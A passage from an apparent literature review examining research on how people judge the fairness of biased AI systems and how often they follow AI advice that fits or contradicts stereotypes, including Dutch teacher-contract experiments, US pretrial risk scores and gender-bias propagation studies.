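In one question, for instance, the model for Race A was right 88% of the time and the model for Race B 78% of the time, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

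- one that was 88% accurate for both races
- one that was 83% accurate for both races
- one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal systems. When participants knew nothing about the separate models, they gave the highest ratings to the system with equal, high accuracy. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, the unequal system had the highest average rating, reliably above the system that split the difference. There was weaker evidence that participants preferred it to the system with high accuracy for everyone, with *p*-values below 0.1 in three of four versions.

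That preference seems odd, because raising accuracy for Race B to 88% would help its patients without harming Race A. The results for training data suggest a reason. When Race A had both more data and higher accuracy, participants showed no reliable preference between the three systems. When Race A had more data but *lower* accuracy, they rated the unequal system reliably higher in three of four comparisons. If a model does badly for Race B because it has too little data, engineers could fix it by collecting more. But a shortage of data can't explain lower accuracy for the race with plenty of data, so participants may have concluded that cancer was really harder to detect in those patients.

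The experiment supports the idea that people tolerate a disparity more when they think it has a real cause. It does not show that stereotypes lead people to think so, since nobody has a stereotype of a group called only "Race A". The researchers also varied accuracy rather than the base rate of cancer, because base rates confuse people. If cancer is rare in a group, a model that always answers "no cancer" will be highly accurate for that group. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the checks for careful answers.

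The best objection to this explanation is that people judge accuracy and fairness separately. They can believe that a disparity is real and still think it wrong to act on it, as many participants in the crowd audit did when they complained that differences they had expected were stereotyping.

### Familiar arrangements

A disparity may also seem fair because it matches existing inequalities. In *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness* (1994), John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji argued that people want to see their society's arrangements as legitimate, even when those arrangements harm them. Stereotypes help by making each group seem suited to its position. This could explain why members of disadvantaged groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of their own group. Earlier psychologists had argued that stereotypes help people feel good about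 themselves or defend their own group's advantages, but neither purpose explains that acceptance.

*Gender Stereotypes: Perception or Rationalization?* (1990), by Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst, shows how this could work. In their experiment, they described a fictional planet where one group mostly worked in the city and another mostly raised children. The individuals in both groups had similar personalities, but participants still came to see each group as having the personality its work called for. This tendency was stronger when the researchers had asked participants to explain why the groups did different work.

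If system justification theory is right, an AI that favors white applicants for analyst jobs seems fair because it leaves people where observers are used to seeing them. An AI with the opposite bias seems to upset the usual arrangement, so people will want a reason for it. Some members of the disadvantaged group should react the same way. Under this theory, people can also accept the disparity first and then form a belief about qualifications to justify it, which reverses the order in the base-rate explanation.

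Two findings from research on algorithms loosely fit this account. Tong and colleagues noticed that participants often judged a system by comparing it with the original accuracy for each race, as if the existing gap were the natural starting point. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that people judge common acts less harshly because they confuse what is usual with what is right. Tax evasion, for example, seems less wrong if everyone does it. People might judge familiar kinds of discrimination less harshly for the same reason. But habit could explain both findings, without any wish to defend society.

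Critics of the theory doubt that such a wish is needed. A later version of the theory predicted that disadvantaged people would sometimes see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do, because they have more discomfort to resolve. Mark Brandt tested this in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), using surveys of about 150,000 people in the US and around the world. The average relationship between disadvantage and perceived legitimacy was usually close to zero or the opposite of what the theory predicted. Defenders can answer that the theory only requires disadvantaged people to have some motive to justify the system, even if it is no stronger than anyone else's. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears (2018) offer a simpler account, in which members of a disadvantaged group may support a system because they hope their group will rise within it, or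 may just be acknowledging how things stand.

Lima and colleagues' participants gave low fairness ratings to an algorithm that prioritised already favoured groups. Of the evidence on biased AI, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that people want to justify existing arrangements, because that motive should have led them to rate the algorithm as fairer. They might have done so if the description had not spelled out who was being favoured, but nobody has shown that this motive affects how people rate biased AI.

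### The apparent neutrality of machines

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that when decisions produced gender or racial disparities, people were less likely to see bias if an algorithm had made them than if a human had. People believe that an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies the same rules to everyone, which seems like equal treatment when discrimination is a risk.

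People who think the rules treat everyone equally can conclude that unequal results come from the people being judged. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that seeing algorithmic decisions as less biased led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against possible discrimination. Members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in the algorithm's decisions.

A belief that machines are neutral should, on its own, also make bias that contradicts a stereotype seem fair. If an algorithm rejected most of the men who applied for engineering jobs, people with this belief should conclude that those men were worse engineers. They may find that harder to accept because no familiar stereotype supports it. If so, the belief in neutrality would make bias that fits a stereotype seem fairer only when combined with a belief about base rates.

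#### Weaker outrage

Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies on how people react when an algorithm discriminates. In the first two, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had found that the first stage of screening systematically gave women lower ratings than men. Some participants read that a self-learning algorithm gave the ratings, and others read that a human resources (HR) specialist did. The first three rows of the table come from a study of 230 people and the last from a study of 770.

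| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| It discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| It was objective | 51 | 25 |
| It had a prejudiced motive | 54 | 72 |
| Participant's moral outrage | 61 | 73 |

Participants clearly recognised the algorithm's discrimination, but it outraged them less than discrimination by a human, mainly because they saw less prejudice behind it. In a later study, the researchers described the algorithm's programmers to participants. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale when the programmers worked for a company known for sexism, almost the same as for a human (5.85), but 4.96 when they worked for an egalitarian company run by women.

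Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest difference between their outrage at a human and at an algorithm. This difference may also have legal consequences. In a study of 225 men, participants rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened out the women, and at 67 when a human had.

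However, outrage differs from perceived fairness. In another of the studies, participants rated the fairness of AeonTech's hiring at only 18 out of 100 with the algorithm and 20 with the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also equally reluctant to agree that men are statistically better at maths (about 20 out of 100 in both cases), which does not fit well with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding about stereotypes. This is possibly because Bigman and colleagues told participants outright that the screening had discriminated, which gave them little reason to blame the women's abilities.

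Researchers also disagree about whether machines seem less prejudiced than humans. Four later studies with 1,252 participants, reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), found that people saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a human who did the same thing. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no overall difference in how biased people thought an algorithm and a human were.

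People look more favourably on AI in public-sector hiring if they have first thought about the flaws of human decisions, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic*. How neutral a machine seems may therefore depend partly on how biased people think the human alternative is.

#### Bad news from a machine

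Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, studied how people judge decisions made about them. In one of their six experiments, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with a colleague over who deserved credit for a project and a job offer. Either an HR manager or an AI system settled the dispute. When students lost, they rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale. When they won, their ratings did not differ reliably. American adults who imagined losing a bonus also rated the AI fairer, by 0.53 points.

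In another experiment, students faced a real but minor setback. They played a game of clicking on dots, and the researchers told all of them that their practice round was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more. Students who thought an AI had made this decision saw it as fairer than those who thought a research assistant had, apparently because they considered the AI unemotional.

Choi and Chao then tested whether people would still give AI this credit after learning that it can be biased. The 1,092 participants imagined being denied a bonus. One group read that an HR manager had made the decision, and another read that an AI had. A third group read that an AI had made it, along with a paragraph explaining that algorithms can learn to copy the biases of human managers.

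The researchers conclude that the warning paragraph removed the AI's advantage over the manager, but their figures do not establish this. They compared each condition with the average of all three. The AI scored 0.14 points above that average without the warning and 0.01 above it with the warning, which puts the manager 0.15 below. The AI's lead was therefore 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. Neither the remaining lead nor the 0.13-point drop appears statistically reliable, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so the warning may have halved the lead, removed it or had no effect.

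None of these decisions involved a stereotype, so the experiments show only that people sometimes give a machine the benefit of the doubt. A person who expects to face a stereotype may have more reason to do so. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) asked unemployed Americans to choose whether an algorithm or a person would assess their chances of finding work, and offered a 50-cent bonus for doing better than another participant. Among women, 66% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man, compared with 39% when it was a woman.

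A second study, about applying for a dream job, found the same pattern at lower levels (46% and 25%). Overall, only a third of its participants chose the algorithm over a human. In a third study, women tended to rate the algorithm as more objective than a man but slightly less objective than a woman, although the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.06). Men similarly rated the algorithm above a woman but not above another man. Participants may therefore have been wary of the other sex in general, rather than reacting to a history of discrimination against their own.

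These women chose an assessor before seeing any results, so we can't tell whether they would have excused a biased one. But their choices do show how biased AI could gain the trust of the people it harms. Austria's public employment service published an algorithm that rated unemployed women as less likely to find work than men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such a system to escape a prejudiced man would still have been rated lower for being a woman.

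### Why congruent bias might look worse

The Austrian algorithm also illustrates the opposite prediction, that people recognise bias more easily when it fits a stereotype. Newspapers called the algorithm sexist for weeks, and Amazon faced similar headlines in 2018 over a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". After years of attention to racism and sexism, people have a clear picture of discrimination as an employer turning away women or Black applicants. Congruent bias matches this picture, which is the reasoning behind O'Brien and colleagues' proposal about stereotypes. People may overlook incongruent bias or mistake it for a diversity programme.

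One of the studies by Bigman and colleagues comes close to testing this. Participants read about technology companies whose screening systematically rated women either lower or higher than men. They rated how much blame and punishment each company deserved and how angry they were with it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a negative score out of 100. Participants also gave positive ratings, such as how much praise each company deserved.

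| Company that screened with an algorithm | Negative score | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm rated women lower (congruent) | 54 | 14 |
| The algorithm rated women higher (incongruent) | 28 | 42 |

Bias that matched the stereotype drew about twice as much condemnation as bias that contradicted it. However, participants read that the company favouring women was in the top 5% of the industry for gender equality and that the other was in the bottom 5%, which presented one bias as an achievement and the other as a failure. Participants also judged the companies rather than the fairness of the algorithms. A fairer test would describe both biases as unexplained errors.

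People may find familiar prejudices easier to spot in a machine than in themselves. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes experiments in which participants were more likely to correct biased decisions they attributed to an algorithm than those they saw as their own. A recruiter who shares an AI's bias might therefore recognise it in the AI's advice, contrary to the confirmation account.

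But people can condemn a bias only if they notice it. In the AeonTech, Amazon and Austria cases, an audit or a newspaper had already identified the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants had to notice it themselves, and most of those who saw the biased scores didn't. Public attention may therefore make bias that fits a stereotype look especially unfair in a report about a system, but have much less effect on someone using the system to assess one applicant at a time.

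| Explanation | Congruent advice | Incongruent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Users check it less and seldom notice the bias | Users look for mistakes and override it more often |
| Believed base rates | Seems accurate to people who believe the groups differ | Seems inaccurate to the same people |
| Familiar arrangements | Seems normal | Seems disruptive and in need of a reason |
| Neutral machines | Seems fairer than the same decision by a human | Also seems fairer, though no stereotype helps explain the result |
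| Public attention (opposite prediction) | Easiest to recognise as discrimination | Easier to overlook or mistake for a remedy |

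## When people follow advice more because it fits a stereotype

If people check expected recommendations less carefully than surprising ones, they should follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype. This selective adherence differs from the two habits researchers have studied most in users of automated advice, automation bias (following a system too often) and algorithm aversion (following it too rarely, often because of having seen it make a mistake). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats these two habits as opposites, but either could lead someone to treat advice about every group the same way.

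### Which teacher loses the contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which of three teachers should lose a contract. For each teacher, they saw a score predicting performance and a written evaluation, but the scores and evaluations disagreed about who was weakest. Participants who chose the teacher with the lowest score were following the score over the written evaluation. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that a human expert had.

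The first experiment, with 605 people, tested only for automation bias. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% followed it, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from an expert. Picking at random would have led a third of participants to choose the teacher with the lowest score, so most people gave more weight to the written evaluation.

This is good evidence that people did not defer to the algorithm in this task, but it may not apply to busier workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that people rely too heavily on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short. Choosing between three teachers, with the contrary evidence in plain view, is easier than reading case files all day. The comparison is also imprecise because, with two equal groups of about 300, the true difference between algorithm and expert could be as large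 as five percentage points in either direction.

The second experiment, with 904 people, added a test of selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch name for some participants and a Moroccan-Dutch name for others. Negative stereotypes about Moroccan-Dutch people are common in the Netherlands, so a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name was advice that fit a stereotype.

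Participants followed the score more often when the teacher had the Moroccan-Dutch name. They did so to a similar extent whether they thought the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers again found no automation bias, so a special trust in machines does not explain the difference between the names.

### Following the score or disfavouring the teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this result as selective adherence, but some participants may have been more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the score was. Their design cannot rule out this baseline bias because no participants made the choice from the written evaluations alone.

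The table shows how two different explanations could produce identical results. The percentages are invented.

| Explanation | Name of lowest-scored teacher | Would choose this teacher without a score | Added by the score | Choose this teacher with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective adherence | Dutch | 8% | 4 points | 12% |
| Selective adherence | Moroccan-Dutch | 8% | 10 points | 18% |
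| Baseline bias only | Dutch | 8% | 4 points | 12% |
| Baseline bias only | Moroccan-Dutch | 14% | 4 points | 18% |

The experiment measured only what is in the last column. Comparing the algorithm with the human expert does not help, because a participant who disfavours the Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of the advice would do so whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

A Moroccan-Dutch teacher is more likely to lose the contract under either explanation. By removing the score, the school could reduce the gap between the names if participants follow the score more when it fits a stereotype, but this would leave the gap unchanged if they have a baseline bias that doesn't depend on the score.

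The two explanations can also overlap. Some participants may have been biased against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher from the start but felt unable to act on that bias until a low score gave them a respectable reason. They would show no bias without the score, so the results would look like selective adherence, even though they trusted the score equally for both teachers.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

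In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants did not follow the score significantly more often when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name, and they showed no automation bias.

The researchers think a national scandal may explain the difference. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often ordered them to repay everything they had received, which pushed many into serious debt. The algorithm it used to help select claims for checking treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

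Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after the scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms, and that the participants therefore took more care with a low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both timing and participants. Civil servants might have behaved differently from other citizens even before the scandal. Their work may have taught them to justify decisions from a written file, or they may expect to answer for their mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that this kind of accountability reduces automation bias, and it might also reduce selective adherence. To separate the effects of the scandal and the job, researchers would have needed to test civil servants before the scandal or other citizens after it.

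The civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment. After months of news about officials discriminating against people with foreign backgrounds, a Moroccan-Dutch name beside a low score would have been an obvious clue. Participants could then have given the answer that seemed respectable, while still making biased decisions at work. This would be a different effect of the scandal from the one the researchers suggest.

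Chance is another possible explanation, even though the third experiment was the largest. Suppose about 12% of participants follow the score, as in the first experiment, and half see each name. A gap between the names would then have to be at least about 4.5 percentage points to be statistically significant in the second experiment. The third experiment would miss a true gap of that size about one time in three, and a larger gap less often.

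The missing no-score condition also makes the civil servants' result harder to interpret. They may have had no baseline bias and given the score the same weight for both teachers. Or they may have leaned towards protecting the Moroccan-Dutch teacher but found a low score more convincing for that teacher than for the Dutch one, and the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

Further experiments could test the scandal explanation more directly. Civil servants should discount an algorithm's low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher more than an expert's if the scandal made them wary of algorithms in particular, but discount both equally if it made them wary of discrimination in general. In either case, selective adherence might return as memories of the scandal fade.

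Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. The scandal shows how much harm officials can do with a biased algorithm, but it doesn't show that they followed the algorithm selectively. The algorithm gave foreign parents higher risk scores, so officials who accepted every warning would also have harmed those parents most. Evidence of selective adherence would have to show that officials questioned warnings about Dutch parents more often than equally strong warnings about foreign parents.

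VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* reports that the three experiments found selective adherence. It doesn't mention that the effect was absent among the civil servants, the participants who most resemble the decision-makers in its title.

No close replication of the Dutch experiments appears to have been published since 2023, though later hiring experiments address a related question. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) concludes from the wider research that algorithmic advice does affect expert decisions, but that the effect depends heavily on context.

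### Risk scores with a control group

Two earlier American experiments had the control group that the Dutch ones lacked. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. Participants read short profiles of 25 defendants, including each defendant's race, and earned more for accurate estimates.

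Some participants also saw a risk score for each defendant. The researchers had built the scoring model from court data on age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and missed court dates, leaving out race and gender.

Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people's estimates of each one. Let *c* be the average estimate from people without the score, *t* the average from people with it, and *r* the score itself. The influence of the score is

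*I* = (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*)

If a defendant's risk score is 50%, and people estimate the risk at 30% without the score and 42% with it, the score's influence is (42 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.6. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Because the formula subtracts *c*, a tendency to see Black defendants as riskier does not by itself count as influence.

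If people show selective adherence, following advice more when it fits the stereotype that links Black people with crime, then scores higher than their own estimates should influence them more for Black defendants, and lower scores should influence them more for white defendants. Only the first prediction held. The influence of higher scores was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, while the influence of lower scores was about 0.6 for both.

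The difference in influence was large, but its practical effect was small because scores that were higher than people's own estimates were only 11 percentage points higher on average. These scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). The difference was significant when the researchers analysed each estimate separately (*p* = 0.003), but that test may overstate the certainty if it treats the 25 estimates from one person as independent.

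Scores that raised estimates also had more influence when defendants had more past convictions or faced a violent charge, but race still predicted influence after the researchers accounted for these factors.

Green and Chen also measured how often participants departed from the score:

| Participant's estimate compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
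| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Race did not predict these departures from the score once the researchers accounted for defendants' records and other characteristics, so the departures are weaker evidence of racial bias than they appear. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more past arrests or convictions, although the score already took these into account. They were in effect counting a criminal record twice, a mistake that someone with no racial stereotype could also make. This raised estimates more for Black defendants because they had longer records on average.

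Participants were also poor judges of whether the score was fair. Among the defendants that a participant saw, the score might wrongly label many more Black people than white people as high risk, or only slightly more. The size of this gap was not reliably related to how fair the participant said the score was.

#### The second experiment

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen repeated the test with 1,156 people, a newly trained model and a different sample of defendants. Among people who saw a plain numerical score, scores higher than the control group's estimates had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap of 0.38 was much larger than the gap of 0.14 in the first experiment.

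Other participants saw the score in one of four different formats. In all four, higher scores again had more influence for Black defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in two. This time the second prediction also had some support. Scores that lowered estimates had more influence for white defendants in all five formats, although the difference was significant in only one.

The gap in the influence of higher scores was smallest, at 0.07, when participants estimated each defendant's risk before seeing the score and could then revise their estimate. This suggests that people treat the groups more evenly when they have to form their own view first.

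But part of the fall may come from a change in how the researchers measured influence. For people who made two estimates, they measured the distance from that person's own first estimate. For everyone else, they measured it from the average estimate of a control group that never saw a score. The two methods can classify the same score differently. If the control group puts a defendant's risk at 40% but one participant starts at 60%, a score of 50% is higher than the control group's average but lower than the participant's first estimate. The figures of 0.38 and 0.07 therefore partly describe different sets of cases.

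When asked how they had made their estimates, only 4.4% of participants said they had considered race, and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it. The rest may have responded to race without noticing, or noticed and preferred not to say so.

Together, these experiments are better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch ones, because they separate the influence of the advice from people's existing leanings. But their participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on each set of cases, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

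### Kentucky's judges

Court records from Kentucky show how real judges responded to risk scores. The state's tool was much simpler than modern AI. The version introduced in March 2011 added up points for the answers to 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had past convictions or a local address (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges saw the resulting risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the total.

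In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that defendants must pay to leave jail before trial. About 90% of cases were in these two categories, but in the months before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them.

If judges had always followed the recommendations, the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). By early 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, and Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

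If the judges had had a strong automation bias, they would have released far more people. But their reluctance to release people may have had little to do with distrust of the tool. As McKay explains, a judge's mistake is visible to everyone when a released defendant commits a crime, but there is no way to see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to reject lenient advice, even if it is usually right.

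*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a later analysis of the same law, found a larger effect. It compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not. The law increased decisions not to set money bail by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk categories. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

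The two findings are compatible. A large fall in money bail can produce only a small rise in releases, because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. Also, a 50% increase from 32% would bring lenient decisions to only about 48%, so judges would still reject the recommendation in roughly half of these cases.

Albright argues that the recommendation influenced judges because a judge who released someone on the state's advice could share the blame if the release went wrong. The risk categories had not changed, and judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. People can therefore follow advice without finding it more convincing, much as a participant in the Dutch experiments might have used a low score as an excuse.

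The Intercept also reported a 2019 study of Kentucky judges. When defendants were labelled "moderate risk", the judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, because leniency towards a Black defendant contradicts the stereotype linking Black people to crime. It could also arise if judges expected more public anger when a Black defendant they had released committed a crime.

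The difference may also have existed before the recommendations. Suppose judges had released 35% of moderate-risk white defendants and 25% of comparable Black defendants without money bail, and the law added 15 points to each. They would then reject the recommendation for 50% of the white defendants and 60% of the Black defendants, even though the recommendation had influenced decisions about both groups equally. Green and Chen report that earlier research on the Kentucky law found the risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. Both findings could be true if judges were already biased against Black defendants and the recommendations did not change that bias.

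## How much of an AI's gender bias reaches its users

People also get AI advice on questions without a checkable answer, such as what a stranger is like. Allan and colleagues measured how much gender bias passes from an AI to its users on such questions, in four experiments with 782 participants. Unlike the Dutch researchers, they recorded how much participants stereotyped people before the participants received any advice.

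### Scoring a first impression

In the first experiment, participants saw photographs of 12 men and 12 women, one at a time. Each face appeared above six character traits: two that people associate with men, two with women and two with neither. Participants picked the two traits that best fitted their first impression. After a short break they did the same for 24 new faces, but this time two of the six traits were highlighted as an AI's recommendations. The researchers had actually chosen these traits in advance. Participants could ignore the recommendations, and learned nothing about how accurate the AI was.

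The traits came from a list of 48 that *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had used to study how stereotypes survive. Earlier raters had scored each trait from 1 (strongly associated with the female stereotype) to 5 (strongly associated with the male one). The list includes feminine traits such as "caring", masculine traits such as "arrogant" and neutral traits such as "secretive".

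A participant's bias is the average score of the traits they chose for men, *M*, minus the average score of those they chose for women, *W*. Before any advice, this difference is their baseline bias. The AI's bias is the same difference for the traits it recommended, *M*ₐ − *W*ₐ. The propagation ratio divides one by the other:

propagation ratio = (*M* − *W*)/(*M*ₐ − *W*ₐ)

Suppose the traits an AI recommends average 3.6 for men and 2.3 for women, so its bias is the difference, 1.3. If a participant who sees this advice chooses traits that average 3.2 for men and 2.7 for women, the participant's bias is 0.5. The ratio of the participant's bias to the AI's is then 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. When the AI recommends feminine traits for men and masculine traits for women, its bias is −1.3, and a participant whose bias is −0.3 has a ratio of 0.23.

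In the first experiment, one group received only stereotypical recommendations (full reinforcement) and another only counter-stereotypical ones (full challenge). For two other groups, the AI paired one gendered trait with one neutral trait, which halved its bias. The second experiment repeated the two full conditions with about twice as many people in each. The third and fourth experiments used written character descriptions instead of highlighted traits.

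### Amplification and reversal

Every group leaned towards gender stereotypes before receiving advice. Advice that reinforced the stereotypes increased this tendency, an effect Allan and colleagues call bias amplification. Advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed the tendency, so that participants described women in more masculine terms than they did men.

| Experiment | Participants | Ratio, full reinforcement | Ratio, full challenge | Gap |
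|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highlighted traits | 203 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2. Highlighted traits | 191 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 3. Descriptions using set words | 192 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 4. Freer descriptions | 196 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The gap between the ratios was statistically significant in the first two experiments but not in the third (*p* = 0.26) or fourth (*p* = 0.09).

The average of the two ratios in each row is a better measure of how far the advice moved people. Baseline bias raises the reinforcing ratio and lowers the challenging one, so it cancels out of the average if both groups started with the same bias. The averages are 0.29, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.46, so the advice shifted people's choices by about 30% to 50% of the AI's own bias.

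The shift was large in both experiments, although their participants differed greatly in race and age. In the first, three quarters of participants were non-white and the average age was 29. In the second, almost nine in ten were white and the average age was 52.

Allan and colleagues present this as the first direct evidence that people's stereotyping grows beyond its usual level when they use a biased AI. But amplification can also occur without a stereotype. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and their answers were slightly biased. An AI trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who used that AI became more biased. One would therefore expect amplification if people simply follow advice some of the time. Showing selective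 adherence would also require finding that reinforcing advice moves people further than challenging advice does.

### How much of the gap was there before the advice

Baseline bias could produce the gap between the ratios even if both kinds of advice moved people equally far. With baseline bias measured as a fraction of the AI's bias, the gap would be twice the baseline. A baseline of 0.08 would therefore explain the whole gap in the first experiment, and baselines of 0.085, 0.03 and 0.055 would explain the gaps in the other three.

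These biases are small. A participant with no bias would, on average, choose a third of the traits from each category. A baseline of 0.08 could mean that a participant's choices for men are 37% masculine traits and 29% feminine traits, while their choices for women are 29% masculine and 37% feminine.

Allan and colleagues plot the baseline bias but don't give the numbers in the text. Their significance tests allow a rough estimate of the smallest baseline bias each group could have had, though this calculation is not in their paper.

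The estimate starts from how much bias people would show by chance. A feminine trait scores 0, a neutral one ½ and a masculine one 1, so the AI's full bias is 1. If someone picks two of the six traits at random for each face, their average score for a face has a variance of 1/15. Over 12 men's faces and 12 women's faces, the variance of their measured bias is 2 × (1/15)/12 = 1/90, so the standard deviation is about 0.105. When participants pick three of nine traits, as in the last two experiments, the standard deviation is about 0.083.

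In the second experiment, each group had about 95 people, so if they had picked at random, the standard error of a group's average bias would be 0.105/√95, or about 0.011. The baseline bias was significant at *p* < 0.001 in both groups, which requires an average at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, or about 0.036 in each group. Baseline bias therefore explains at least 0.07 of the 0.17 gap. The table applies the same method to all four experiments.

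| Experiment | Gap between the ratios | Minimum due to baseline bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 (the whole gap) |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These minimums assume that participants' measured biases vary at least as much as they would if participants picked traits at random. People also differ in how much they stereotype, which would raise the minimums. But if participants tended to balance each masculine trait with a feminine one, their measured biases would vary less and the minimums would be lower.

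On these figures, baseline bias explains at least about two fifths of the gap in the first two experiments, and possibly all of it. In the fourth experiment, the group that received reinforcing advice happened to start with a somewhat stronger bias than the group that received challenging advice (*p* = 0.08), which widened the gap further.

The two groups that received weaker advice in the first experiment, however, provide some evidence that part of the gap is a real effect of the advice. The AI's bias was half as large for them, so the same baseline bias should add twice as much to the gap. If baseline bias explained the whole 0.16 gap under full advice, the gap under weaker advice should have been about 0.32. It was only 0.17, with ratios of 0.38 and 0.21. But with about 50 people per group, a shortfall of that size could easily be due to chance.

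The data are online, so other researchers could settle much of this by subtracting each participant's baseline bias from their bias with advice. The difference could still partly reflect people stereotyping more or less as they get used to the task, because every participant judged the first set of faces without advice and no group judged a second set that way.

### Why people resisted advice about men

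Allan and colleagues also counted how often participants picked the recommended traits. For women's faces, it made no difference whether the advice reinforced or challenged stereotypes. For men's faces, participants accepted feminine traits less often than masculine ones. The pattern appeared in all four experiments.

The researchers suggest that people are more attached to stereotypes of men than of women because campaigns for gender equality have spent decades challenging the idea that women are not assertive or ambitious, but have done much less to challenge the idea that men are not gentle. They compare this to a finding that GPT models more readily portray women in traditionally masculine roles than men in feminine ones.

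They reject the simpler explanation that people dislike applying feminine traits to strangers, because participants accepted those traits for women as readily as masculine ones. But a general preference for masculine traits could exist without showing up in the results for women's faces, because it would counteract the effect of the stereotype and the two could cancel out. For men's faces, it would add to the stereotype's effect.

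Something like this appears in the experiments by Dallimore and colleagues, which used the same traits without any AI. Participants memorised traits that the researchers had assigned evenly to eight men and eight women, and then tried to recall who had which. Each person's answers, mistakes included, became the material for the next person to learn, in chains of four. Stereotypes gradually re-emerged. Across the first three experiments, the answers of the first and last people in the chains contained these proportions of each kind of trait:

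| | Men's faces | Women's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine traits | 40% | 34% |
| Feminine traits | 31% | 35% |

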